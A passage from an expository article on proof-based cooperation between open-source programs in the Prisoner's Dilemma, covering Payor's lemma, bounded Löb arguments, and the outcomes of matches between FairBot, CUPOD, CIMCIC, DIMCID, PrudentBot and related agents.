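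In another design, the group's members delegate the decision to a shared process X. They cooperate if S proves that X activates, and X activates if S proves that a proof of its activation would make them all cooperate. The logic is simpler because only X's condition is circular. Payor does not clearly prefer this design, because a central process can be manipulated if nobody reliably checks its work.

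Payor had hoped to find methods that work where Löb's theorem does not. While writing these designs down, he noticed that their shared mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, and he used it to give a new proof of the theorem. In a later note he wrote that he still thinks the constructions are better founded, though he had no good explanation for why.

### How much shorter the proofs are

Critch estimated that the new proof of group cooperation is roughly a third as long as one that begins by proving Löb's theorem, at about 6 lines of logic instead of 18. Including Löb's theorem in the count is reasonable, because any proof that a program finds by searching has to contain every step. But the budget k limits the number of symbols, and lines vary greatly in length. In the bounded setting, much of the length comes from coded proofs about other proofs, so the ratio of lines is a poor guide to how much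 smaller k could be.

### Payor's lemma with proof lengths counted

In all these results the box stands for proofs of any length. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* names limits on proof length as the next step towards realism, since the programs have limited time to reason about each other. In the discussion under his post, Critch described the bounded version he expected to be true, though he had not yet written out the calculations precisely. Suppose there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Then x has a proof of medium length.

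The two boxes need different length limits, as counting symbols in the table shows. Let f(k) be the limit for the inner box and g(k) the limit for the outer one. Line 2 turns an f(k)-symbol proof of x into a proof of □_f x → x that is about c·log k symbols longer. For line 3 to apply to this proof, g(k) must be at least f(k) + c·log k. Line 5 specialises one general proof, which also takes only about log k symbols. A bounded Payor's lemma is easier to prove than the bounded Löb theorem because it never requires reasoning in S about the checking of an arbitrary long proof, which line 6 of the bounded Löb proof does require.

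The programs that would use it can be exploited. Such a program cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most g(k) symbols, that □_f x → x. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so it is enough to prove that x has no proof of at most f(k) symbols. If no such proof exists, S can show this by listing and checking every text of up to f(k) symbols. Suppose one member of the group is DefectBot, so that x is false. If g(k) is exponentially larger than f(k), the program finds this long proof of □_f x → x and cooperates with DefectBot.

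Keeping g(k) only slightly above f(k) rules out the long list, but there might be a much shorter proof that no proof of x exists. Whether S has such short proofs is closely related to a problem that Duclaux and colleagues describe as open. FairBotₖ does not have this weakness at any budget, because it acts only on proofs that its opponent cooperates.

Another participant in the forum discussion proposed a program that makes the inner proof limit longer than the outer one. For each length i from 1 to k in turn, it looks for a proof of at most i symbols that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most i + c symbols, then my opponent cooperates", where c is a constant. It cooperates if it finds one. The idea is that S can then prove this cooperation in at most i + c symbols, so the "if" part is true and, by soundness, the opponent cooperates. According to the proposal, two such programs cooperate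 if both budgets are large enough and otherwise both defect. They can also cooperate with FairBotₙ.

The constant c looks too small. To prove that the program has found a proof of i symbols, S has to check that proof, which takes E(i), a multiple of i even in the linear case. If the inner limit is E(i) + c instead, the safety argument works, but the opponent needs a larger budget because it has to handle longer proofs.

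### Probable belief in place of proof

Programs that read each other's code may still be unsure what the other will do, for instance when they have no time to find a proof. A natural response is to replace proof with confidence, so that □x means that x has probability greater than some fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. Löb's theorem does not hold under this definition. Suppose c is 0.9, x is "this lottery ticket wins", and S proves that x has a probability of one in a million. Then S proves that □x is false, so it proves □x → x, but it does not prove that the ticket wins.

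In March 2023 Abram Demski asked in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* whether Payor's lemma does better, and found that its proof still works with only two assumptions about probability: whatever S proves has probability 1, and if S proves x → y, then y is at least as probable as x.

The original proof uses joining, which fails for probabilities. With a threshold of c = 0.9, if x has probability 0.91 and x → y has probability 0.92, the probability of y can be as low as 0.83. But the lemma uses joining only at line 2, where the implication comes from line 1 and is a theorem of S. Demski's second assumption is enough for that case.

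Demski marked the post "too good to be true?" and was not sure that its assumptions are reasonable. Both assumptions hold if every sentence, including contradictions, has probability 1. Further axioms rule this out, but a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can run into sentences like "this sentence is improbable", and Demski had not shown that the full set of axioms is consistent. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (November 2023), Yudhister Kumar derived a version of the lemma in an existing logic of this kind and applied it to group cooperation. Kumar later added that this post's framing was somewhat confused, but stood by some of its core intuitions. *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong reference page last edited in May 2026, still says that the lemma would provide cooperation under uncertainty "if it works out".

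Even if the axioms are consistent, programs that would rely on the lemma face two problems. First, the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) → x, must still be a theorem of S. Second, the members of the group may act on probable beliefs, but S must prove with certainty that they act this way.

The other problem is safety, because a program can end up cooperating with DefectBot. Suppose a program cooperates whenever □x → x has probability greater than c, and its group includes DefectBot. S proves that x is false, so x is no more probable than a contradiction. If we add the axiom that contradictions have probability 0, S proves that □x is false. It therefore proves □x → x, which gives that statement probability 1, and the program cooperates with DefectBot. In the version with proofs, Löb's theorem rules out this outcome, but the theorem fails for probabilities.

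## Agents that search for other statements

Designing FairBotₖ involves choosing which sentence it tries to prove and which action it takes if the search fails. Critch and colleagues vary both choices but keep the bounded search. Some of the resulting programs do the opposite of what their short descriptions suggest, and the 2022 paper gives a wrong answer for one of them.

### Cooperate unless proof of defection

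CUPODₖ exchanges the two actions everywhere in FairBotₖ's code. Its name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

```
CUPOD_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "opponent, run on CUPOD_k's code, returns D"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof of p in S, return D
    return C
```

CUPODₖ never exploits anyone. The soundness argument that rules out (C, D) for FairBotₖ rules out (D, C) for CUPODₖ.

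Other programs can exploit CUPODₖ, however. If its budget is too small to prove that DefectBot defects, it returns C and gets 0. Even when the budget is large, a defector can still exploit it by adding a comment longer than k symbols to its own code. Because p contains that code, any proof of p then exceeds the budget. This does not work against FairBotₖ, which defects when its search fails.

Critch and colleagues ask what two copies of CUPODₖ do when k is 10¹². For large k, both defect, even though each cooperates by default and defects only if it first proves that the other defects. The proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy also works with D in place of C. A short enough proof that CUPODₖ defects against its copy would make it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem it does. At very small budgets no such proof fits, and both copies cooperate. A budget large enough for the proof therefore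 lowers each copy's payoff from 2 to 1.

CUPODₖ does worse than FairBotₖ at reaching mutual cooperation, though many readers expected it to do better because it never exploits its opponent. Critch and colleagues draw a practical lesson from this result. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they reveal their inner workings, each may become able to prove that the other will defect, and both then defect. The paper suggests that institutions that expect to become transparent should first adopt policies like FairBotₖ's.

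### Cooperate if my cooperation implies yours

FairBotₖ needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCICₖ, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", needs only a proof of a conditional sentence:

```
CIMCIC_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "if CIMCIC_k, run on opponent's code, returns C,
        then opponent, run on CIMCIC_k's code, returns C"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
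        if s is a proof of p in S, return C
    return D
```

An implication with a false "if" part is true, so p is true whenever CIMCICₖ defects, even if the opponent is DefectBot. That looks dangerous for a program that cooperates when it proves p, but CIMCICₖ is unexploitable:

1. Suppose that CIMCICₖ returns C against some opponent.
2. It has then found a proof of p, and S is sound, so p is true.
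3. The "if" part of p is true, because CIMCICₖ returns C.
4. The "then" part must therefore be true as well, so the opponent returns C.

Against DefectBot, p therefore has no proof within the budget, so CIMCICₖ defects. Its defection makes p true, but every proof of p has more than k symbols, as with the true sentence in FairBotₖ's match with TrickBot.

When CIMCICₖ plays an exact copy of itself, both parts of p are the same sentence, so p has the form "if a, then a". This is a truth of logic with a very short proof, and the copies cooperate if that proof fits within the budget. Critch and colleagues prove the result with the bounded Löb theorem, but the proof for exact copies does not require it.

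The proof that FairBotₖ and CIMCICₖ cooperate with each other does need the bounded Löb theorem. Let x[k] be the sentence "FairBotₖ and CIMCICₖ both return C against each other", and suppose that x[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Adding a few lines gives a proof that CIMCICₖ cooperates, which is what FairBotₖ searches for. Adding a few lines also gives a proof of CIMCICₖ's conditional, because "if a, then b" follows from b. For large k, the added lines fit into the remaining k/2 symbols, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. S can therefore prove □_f x[k] → x[k] for all large k, with f(k) = k/2. By the theorem, the outcome is (C, C) for all large k.

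Without a length limit, CIMCIC's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. If S proves p, it can also prove that CIMCIC finds this proof and cooperates, and therefore, by p, that the opponent cooperates. With a length limit, the two rules can differ, because this combined proof is longer than the proof of p and may exceed the limit.

CIMCICₖ needs a shorter proof than FairBotₖ to cooperate with the plain simulator, which runs its opponent and copies the result. If CIMCICₖ cooperates, the simulator does too, and CIMCICₖ can prove this conditional directly from the simulator's code. FairBotₖ also cooperates with the simulator at large budgets, but it has to find the longer proof that Löb's theorem supplies.

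PDUPOC, another program from the 2022 paper, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. When PDUPOC plays a copy of itself, a proof that PDUPOC cooperates with probability at least q would make that statement true, so the bounded Löb theorem applies again. With q = 0.9 and a large budget, both copies cooperate with probability at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

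### FairBotₖ against CUPODₖ

In this match, FairBotₖ looks for a proof that CUPODₖ returns C, and CUPODₖ looks for a proof that FairBotₖ returns D. If FairBotₖ's search succeeds, the outcome is (C, C). If CUPODₖ's search succeeds, it is (D, D), and if both fail, it is (D, C). By soundness, the two searches cannot both succeed. Löb's theorem does not help, because each program is trying to prove a sentence that is true only if the other program's search fails.

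Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is (D, C) for large k but left the question open. They rejected an argument from symmetry, in which the programs are mirror images and so must play opposite actions, and (D, C) is the only such outcome where FairBotₖ isn't exploited. They objected that exchanging C and D in a program's code doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if S encodes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about C may have no counterpart of the same length about D.

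Duclaux and colleagues made the argument valid by choosing an S that treats the two actions alike. Its axiom about the two action symbols, written here as c_C and c_D, does not specify which is 0 and which is 1. S also includes this axiom with c_C and c_D exchanged.

Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same number of symbols. Each logical step is still valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which constants a formula contains. The axioms of Peano arithmetic contain neither symbol, so they stay the same. The axiom about the actions becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its exchanged version does.

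The next step is to make the exchanged version of a sentence about programs refer to the mirror-image programs. This fails if S refers to programs by plain code numbers. A number contains neither c_C nor c_D, so exchanging the two symbols in "CooperateBot returns C" gives "CooperateBot returns D", which is false.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore name programs by expressions that contain the two symbols. Let rewrite(u, w, x) be the function that takes the program with code number x and replaces every action coded 0 with u and every action coded 1 with w. Suppose that C is coded 0 and D is coded 1, and that CooperateBot has code number 50 and DefectBot 70. Both names use the smaller number:

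- CooperateBot is rewrite(c_C, c_D, 50), which leaves the program unchanged.
- DefectBot is rewrite(c_D, c_C, 50), which exchanges the program's actions and gives 70.

Exchanging c_C and c_D now turns each name into the other, so the sentence "CooperateBot, run on DefectBot's code, returns C" becomes "DefectBot, run on CooperateBot's code, returns D". The same method works for any program and its mirror image, and it also applies to the sentences that a program searches for.

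If a program searches for a proof of some sentence, its mirror image searches with the same budget for a proof of the exchanged sentence, and either both searches succeed or both fail. The remaining steps of a run also have mirror images, so replacing both programs in a match with their mirror images reverses both actions.

The outcome of FairBotₖ against CUPODₖ follows in four steps:

1. Let (a, b) be the outcome, so FairBotₖ plays a and CUPODₖ plays b.
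2. The mirror image of FairBotₖ is CUPODₖ, and the other way round. Replacing both programs gives the match of CUPODₖ against FairBotₖ, in which CUPODₖ now plays the opposite of a.
3. This is the original match with the players listed in the other order, so CUPODₖ also plays b. Hence b is the opposite of a, and the outcome is (C, D) or (D, C).
4. FairBotₖ is unexploitable, which rules out (C, D). The outcome is (D, C).

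The argument doesn't rely on estimates of proof length, so it holds at every budget, even those too small for any proof. FairBotₖ gets 3 and CUPODₖ gets 0.

This short argument shows that CUPODₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ. FairBotₖ cannot find a version of it, even with a large budget, because step 4 relies on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove. S also has no general proof that CUPODₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ for every k. Such a proof would have a fixed length, so for large k its specialised version would fit within the budget and FairBotₖ would return C, which it never does. For a single k, S can prove that CUPODₖ cooperates by writing out CUPODₖ's failed search, but that proof always has more than k symbols.

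### What the swapping argument needs

The argument requires a proof and its mirror image to have exactly the same length. If c_D counted as two symbols and c_C as one, a proof of exactly k symbols could have a mirror image that is too long, and one search might succeed where its counterpart fails. Duclaux and colleagues therefore count every symbol as one. They also include the exchanged axiom, since deriving it from the original would add steps. Critch and colleagues had left S largely unspecified, so the result settles their problem for this particular system. In a system without the symmetry, unexploitability still rules out (C, D), but the argument does not determine which of the other three outcomes occurs.

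The two programs must also have equal budgets. Suppose CUPOD's budget is large enough for a proof that checks every text of at most k symbols. If FairBotₖ defects, CUPOD can prove this and will defect too, so the outcome (D, C) is impossible.

The plain simulator is a check on this reasoning. Its code mentions neither C nor D, so swapping the two leaves it unchanged. If it returned one action against a copy of itself, it would also have to return the other, which is impossible. The simulator in fact runs forever against its copy.

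Exchanging the actions also shows that two copies of CUPODₖ defect at exactly the budgets at which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. The mirror image of CIMCICₖ is DIMDIDₖ, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's defection. CIMCICₖ is unexploitable, so by the same four steps, the outcome of CIMCICₖ against DIMDIDₖ is (D, C) at every budget.

### Defect if my cooperation implies your defection

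DIMCIDₖ is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove that the opponent would take advantage of its cooperation:

```
DIMCID_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "if DIMCID_k, run on opponent's code, returns C,
        then opponent, run on DIMCID_k's code, returns D"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof of p in S, return D
    return C
```

Critch and colleagues ask, in an exercise marked as easy, how DIMCIDₖ plays against CooperateBot, and their answer is (C, C). However, p is false only if DIMCIDₖ cooperates, because if DIMCIDₖ defects, the "if" part of p is false and p is true. Their answer is still a natural one, since CooperateBot always cooperates and p therefore appears to be false.

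Duclaux and colleagues prove that for every opponent q, DIMCIDₖ defects once k is large enough. Let d[k] be the sentence "DIMCIDₖ, run on q's code, returns D".

1. Suppose that d[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Since d[k] contradicts the "if" part of p, a few more lines give a proof of p. For large k these lines fit into the other k/2 symbols.
2. DIMCIDₖ finds this proof of p and returns D, so d[k] is true.
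3. S can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all large k at once, so it proves □_f d[k] → d[k], with f(k) = k/2.
4. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves d[k] for every k above some threshold. S is sound, so DIMCIDₖ defects.

Their proof, as written, uses the full budget k in step 1, which leaves no room for the extra lines. Halving the limit fixes this. Critch and colleagues had already halved the limit in 2022, when they proved that DIMCIDₖ defects against a copy of itself and against CUPODₖ. They were close to the general result, but their proofs assumed that both programs defect, when assuming only that DIMCIDₖ defects is enough.

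The proof does not use q's behaviour, but the threshold depends on q because p contains q's code. DIMCIDₖ cooperates with any opponent whose code is too long for p to fit within the budget. Above the threshold, DIMCIDₖ acts exactly like DefectBot. Against CooperateBot the outcome is (D, C), so DIMCIDₖ exploits an opponent that always cooperates, even though it was designed to avoid being exploited.

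This also settles the outcome of FairBotₖ against DIMCIDₖ, another question that the 2022 paper left open. For large k, DIMCIDₖ defects, so the sentence that FairBotₖ tries to prove is false and has no proof of any length. FairBotₖ therefore defects too, giving (D, D).

CIMCICₖ and DIMCIDₖ both look for a proof of a conditional about their own cooperation, but CIMCICₖ is safe, while DIMCIDₖ defects against everyone. When CIMCICₖ finds a proof, it cooperates. This makes the "if" part of its sentence true, so the opponent has to cooperate for the sentence to hold. When DIMCIDₖ finds a proof, it defects, which makes the "if" part false and the sentence true whatever the opponent does. The conditional in S differs from the ordinary English "if I cooperate, you will defect", which is a claim about how the other player would respond.

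The mirror image of DIMCIDₖ cooperates if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's cooperation. It has the opposite fault to DIMCIDₖ, because at large proof budgets it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

### Outcomes and descriptions

The table lists the first program's action first.

| Match | Outcome | Budgets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPODₖ and CUPODₖ | (D, D) | large k | bounded Löb theorem |
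| CIMCICₖ and CIMCICₖ | (C, C) | large k | the sentence is "if a, then a" |
| FairBotₖ and CIMCICₖ | (C, C) | large k | bounded Löb theorem |
| FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ | (D, C) | every k | swapping and unexploitability |
| DIMCIDₖ and CooperateBot | (D, C) | large k | bounded Löb theorem |
| FairBotₖ and DIMCIDₖ | (D, D) | large k | DIMCIDₖ defects, so FairBotₖ finds no proof |

The default action in a program such as "cooperate unless proof of defection" matters only if the proof search fails. A better way to predict a match is to assume that the program has found its proof and check whether the resulting action makes the sentence true. If it does, and S can prove this for all large k, then by the bounded Löb theorem the program finds a proof at large budgets and never reaches its default. This test doesn't settle matches such as CUPODₖ against CIMCICₖ, where a program may have to prove that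 its opponent's search fails.

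## When an agent must prove that another search fails

With a large enough budget, FairBotₖ cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. To avoid this, an agent has to distinguish CooperateBot from programs that cooperate only conditionally. PrudentBot does so by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. If the opponent searches for proofs, this means proving that a search fails, which is harder than proving that one succeeds.

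### The dispute over exploiting CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a flaw. They consider the objection that cooperating with a blindly trusting agent is a merit, and reply that this view treats programs too much like people. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to do so. Formally, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if the person cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, though in the second case the payoffs would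 no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example shows that unconditional cooperation doesn't by itself earn cooperation in return. Defecting against CooperateBot is better if the payoffs include everything the other player cares about, as they are supposed to. When CooperateBot plays for a person, that may well include the person's loss.

The effects on other matches are less clear. Critch and colleagues point out that agents that exploit CooperateBots could drive them out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. A DefectBot gets 3 from every CooperateBot but only 1 from every FairBot. FairBots don't reduce the number of CooperateBots, because a CooperateBot gets 2 from a FairBot, the same payoff that FairBots get from each other.

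Critch and colleagues list as a merit of FairBotₖ that it rewards legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that others can easily verify. FairBotₖ doesn't reward a program made of unreadable "spaghetti code", even if that program would have cooperated. CooperateBot's cooperation is as legible as possible, but an agent that exploits it leaves it with the worst payoff in the game.

An agent that exploits CooperateBot can also lose the cooperation of other agents. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, simulates its opponent's match against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action in that match. At large budgets, FairBotₖ and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other, but TitForTatBot defects against any agent that exploits CooperateBot. Compared with FairBotₖ, such an agent gains one unit against CooperateBot and loses at least one against TitForTatBot.

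No agent does best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any behaviour. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect TrollBot to arise naturally. TitForTatBot's rule is less contrived, so whether an agent gains by exploiting CooperateBot depends on which programs it is likely to meet.

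### PrudentBot without length limits

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA is Peano arithmetic, and PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent. We call the two conditions the cooperation search and the DefectBot test. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. The cooperation search makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself.

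The test needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails, and so cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this because it assumes that PA is consistent, and a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PrudentBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails for the same reason, so PrudentBot also passes the test.

PA can verify that PA+1 has these proofs. PA therefore proves that, against FairBot or a copy of itself, PrudentBot cooperates if its cooperation search succeeds. This is the same situation as with two separately written FairBots, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. If the test used PA instead, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot would pass it, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

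A test in a stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 passes only if the test uses PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. The stronger test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still cooperates only if its cooperation search proves that the opponent cooperates with it.

FairBot and PrudentBot fail to reach mutual cooperation with some cooperative opponents. One example from Barasz and colleagues is WaitFairBotₙ, which cooperates if PA+n is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA cannot prove that PA+n is consistent, so it cannot prove that WaitFairBotₙ cooperates with anyone. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore defect against it. More generally, the paper states that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBotₙ for large enough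 n.

### Why the agent has to consider another match

It may seem clumsy that PrudentBot examines a match that isn't taking place. Barasz and colleagues show that some such check is unavoidable. Let X be a modal agent, one defined by a formula about provability, and suppose that this formula mentions only the opponent's action against X. If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, X also cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof is short:

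1. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so PA has such a proof.
2. PA can check this proof. It therefore also proves that FairBot finds it and cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X as well. The formula for X depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action against X, and this is now the same for both opponents.
4. X therefore plays the same action against both. It cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

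The two opponents differ only in why they cooperate. This difference shows in their matches against DefectBot, but not in anything PA proves about their actions against X.

The theorem does not apply to programs that compare texts. A FairBot modified to defect against CooperateBot's exact text would satisfy both requirements, but it would still cooperate with a copy of CooperateBot that had a comment added to its code.

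### AntiBot and the cost of certifying a failure

A runnable version of PrudentBot must find both proofs within a budget. To test whether FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, it needs a proof in S that FairBotₖ's search fails. Listing and checking every string of up to k symbols always gives such a proof, but its length grows exponentially with k.

One might hope that every failed search of budget k has a certificate of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a self-defeating program, AntiBotₖ:

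```
AntiBot_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "AntiBot_k, run on opponent's code, returns D"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof of p in S, return C
    return D
```

AntiBotₖ does the opposite of whatever it proves about itself:

1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBotₖ finds it and returns C. But S is sound, so p is true and AntiBotₖ returns D. This is a contradiction, so p has no such proof.
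2. The search therefore fails and AntiBotₖ returns D, which makes p true.
3. A proof that the search fails, followed by a few lines about AntiBotₖ's code, is a proof of p. By step 1 it has more than k symbols in total.

The sentence p is equivalent to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", which is Gödel's sentence with a length limit.

AntiBotₖ shows only that *some* failed searches have no certificate within their own budget. Its sentence p is true, and that truth depends on p having no short proof. When FairBotₖ plays DefectBot, however, it searches for a proof of a sentence that is false and easy to refute. Such failures might be easier to certify.

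### Consistency up to n symbols

When a sentence is easy to refute, proving that the search for a proof of it fails is nearly the same as proving the bounded consistency statement Con(n) for some n. Con(n) is the statement that no proof in S of length at most n derives a contradiction.

Suppose, for illustration, that FairBotₖ plays DefectBot with k = 1,000,000 and that S can refute "DefectBot returns C" in 500 symbols. If that sentence also had a proof of a million symbols, the two together would give a contradiction of about 1,000,500 symbols. Con(1,000,500) therefore implies that the search fails. Conversely, any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few lines, so if S had a contradiction of 999,500 symbols, FairBotₖ would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. The failure of the search therefore implies Con(999,500). To prove within k symbols that the search fails, S needs a proof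 of Con(n) that is hardly longer than n.

S proves Con(n) for each n, but it cannot prove the general statement that Con(n) holds for all n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) gives the history of a separate question, how long the individual proofs must be.

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that any proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some positive constant ε. The argument uses AntiBot's sentence p. If p had a proof of k symbols, S could prove that this proof exists. Since p denies that it exists, S would then have a contradiction only moderately longer than the second proof. S therefore has a short proof that consistency up to that length implies p. Every proof of p has more than k symbols, so a proof of the consistency statement cannot be much shorter than that. The value of ε depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that a given proof exists. With the degree-16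 limit that Duclaux and colleagues established, the argument gives an ε of about 1/16, so for n = 10³² it guarantees only that the proof has at least about 100 symbols.

Pudlák proved a much higher lower bound, proportional to n/(log n)², for proof systems with an extra rule for naming an object once S has proved that such an object exists.

In the other direction, Pudlák proved in 1986 that Peano arithmetic has proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n. No formula in a proof of n symbols is longer than n, so the argument needs a definition of truth only for sentences of limited complexity. S can give such a definition, although it cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic. It can then show that every line of the proof is true and therefore not a contradiction. The hard part is keeping the definition and these arguments short. Pudlák later reduced the bound to a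 constant multiple of n for certain systems with finitely many axioms and the extra naming rule. That result does not cover Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms.

The polynomial bound carries over to S. S differs from Peano arithmetic only in its two action symbols, and replacing them with 0 and 1 turns a contradiction in S into one in Peano arithmetic. Duclaux and colleagues measure tree-shaped proofs, while Pudlák's proofs are lists of lines. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) cites conversions between such formats that lengthen a proof at most polynomially.

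These bounds don't settle whether *about n* symbols are enough, because the lower bounds are below n and the polynomial upper bound may be far above it. Even a proof of 2n symbols would be too long for a search whose budget is n. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, the question is open. The answer may depend on details of the proof format, since a conversion that doubles the length of every proof matters here but not for a polynomial bound.

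### Nine undecided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues considered 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy. They determined the outcome of 69 pairs at large budgets. For each of the other nine, they proved what happens if a certain search succeeds and what happens if it fails, but not whether it succeeds. All nine involve FairBotₖ or CIMCICₖ, which cooperate only after finding a proof.

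When FairBotₖ plays CupodTrollBotₖ, CupodTrollBotₖ searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPODₖ's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. FairBotₖ is a different program, so the search fails and CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ has to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBotₖ's search, which also has budget k, fails. If such a proof exists, the outcome is (C, C). If not, FairBotₖ defects and the outcome is (D, C). The difficulty comes entirely from CupodTrollBotₖ's use of proof search. If it compared its opponent's code with CUPODₖ's directly, the proof system S would have a short proof that they differ, and FairBotₖ would cooperate at large budgets.

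If FairBotₖ finds its proof, S can prove the bounded consistency statement Con(n) for an n that is less than k by at most a multiple of log k. The length of that consistency proof exceeds k by at most a multiple of (log k)². At k = 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, log k is 40 and its square is 1,600, so both differences are tiny compared with k unless the constants are enormous. So if S has no such proofs of its own consistency, FairBotₖ's search must fail. The same holds for all nine pairs.

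CUPODₖ against CIMCICₖ, which Critch and colleagues had left open, is also among the nine. CUPODₖ searches for a proof that CIMCICₖ defects, and CIMCICₖ for a proof that its own cooperation implies CUPODₖ's. Since CUPODₖ never exploits its opponent, three cases remain, with CUPODₖ's action first:

| CIMCICₖ's search | CUPODₖ's search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | (C, C) |
| fails | succeeds | (D, D) |
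| fails | fails | (C, D) |

Each program searches for a proof that depends on the other's search failing. CUPODₖ has to show that CIMCICₖ finds nothing, since otherwise CIMCICₖ would cooperate. CIMCICₖ has to show that if it cooperates, CUPODₖ finds no proof that CIMCICₖ defects. This is true if S is consistent, but to prove it, S would have to prove as much of its own consistency as the argument needs. Duclaux and colleagues show that if either search succeeds, S has a proof of Con(n) of about n symbols. If no such proofs exist, both searches fail and CUPODₖ gets 0. If they do exist, the outcome is still undetermined, because they would not by themselves show which search succeeds.

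Swapping the two actions turns the match between CUPODₖ and CIMCICₖ into FairBotₖ against DIMDIDₖ, another of the nine pairs, so solving either match solves the other. If the proof searches had no length limits, the outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC would be (C, D), because S cannot prove that either unlimited search fails.

For their other calculations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no certificate fits within its budget, and then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

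### PrudentBot with one budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. They also doubted whether known results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it does exist, and define it with the same system and the same budget for both searches:

```
PrudentBot_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "opponent, run on PrudentBot_k's code, returns C"
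    let q be the sentence "opponent, run on DefectBot's code, returns D"
    if p and q each have a proof in S of at most k symbols, return C
    return D
```

They give PrudentBotₖ's outcomes at large budgets against 14 programs, including itself. Six of these outcomes depend on whether certificates fit. The table shows five of those six and three of the others, with PrudentBotₖ's action listed first.

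| Opponent | If no certificate fits | If the certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | (D, C) |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| TitForTatBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| FairBotₖ | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBotₖ | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCICₖ | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CUPODₖ | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| DIMDIDₖ | (D, C) | (D, D) |

If no certificate fits, PrudentBotₖ defects against all 14 programs, including its own copy. FairBotₖ passes the DefectBot test only if PrudentBotₖ can prove that FairBotₖ's search fails, and that proof is too long without a certificate that fits. If the certificates fit, PrudentBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ, CIMCICₖ and itself, as the unlimited version does. The extra certificates also let CUPODₖ and DIMDIDₖ prove that PrudentBotₖ defects, and so avoid being exploited.

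So the program exists, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with FairBot and with itself while exploiting CooperateBot, which is what made PrudentBot interesting.

### A larger budget for the DefectBot test

The unlimited PrudentBot uses a stronger system for its DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". Neither they nor Pudlák work out what a larger budget would achieve, so the following is a sketch, not a published theorem.

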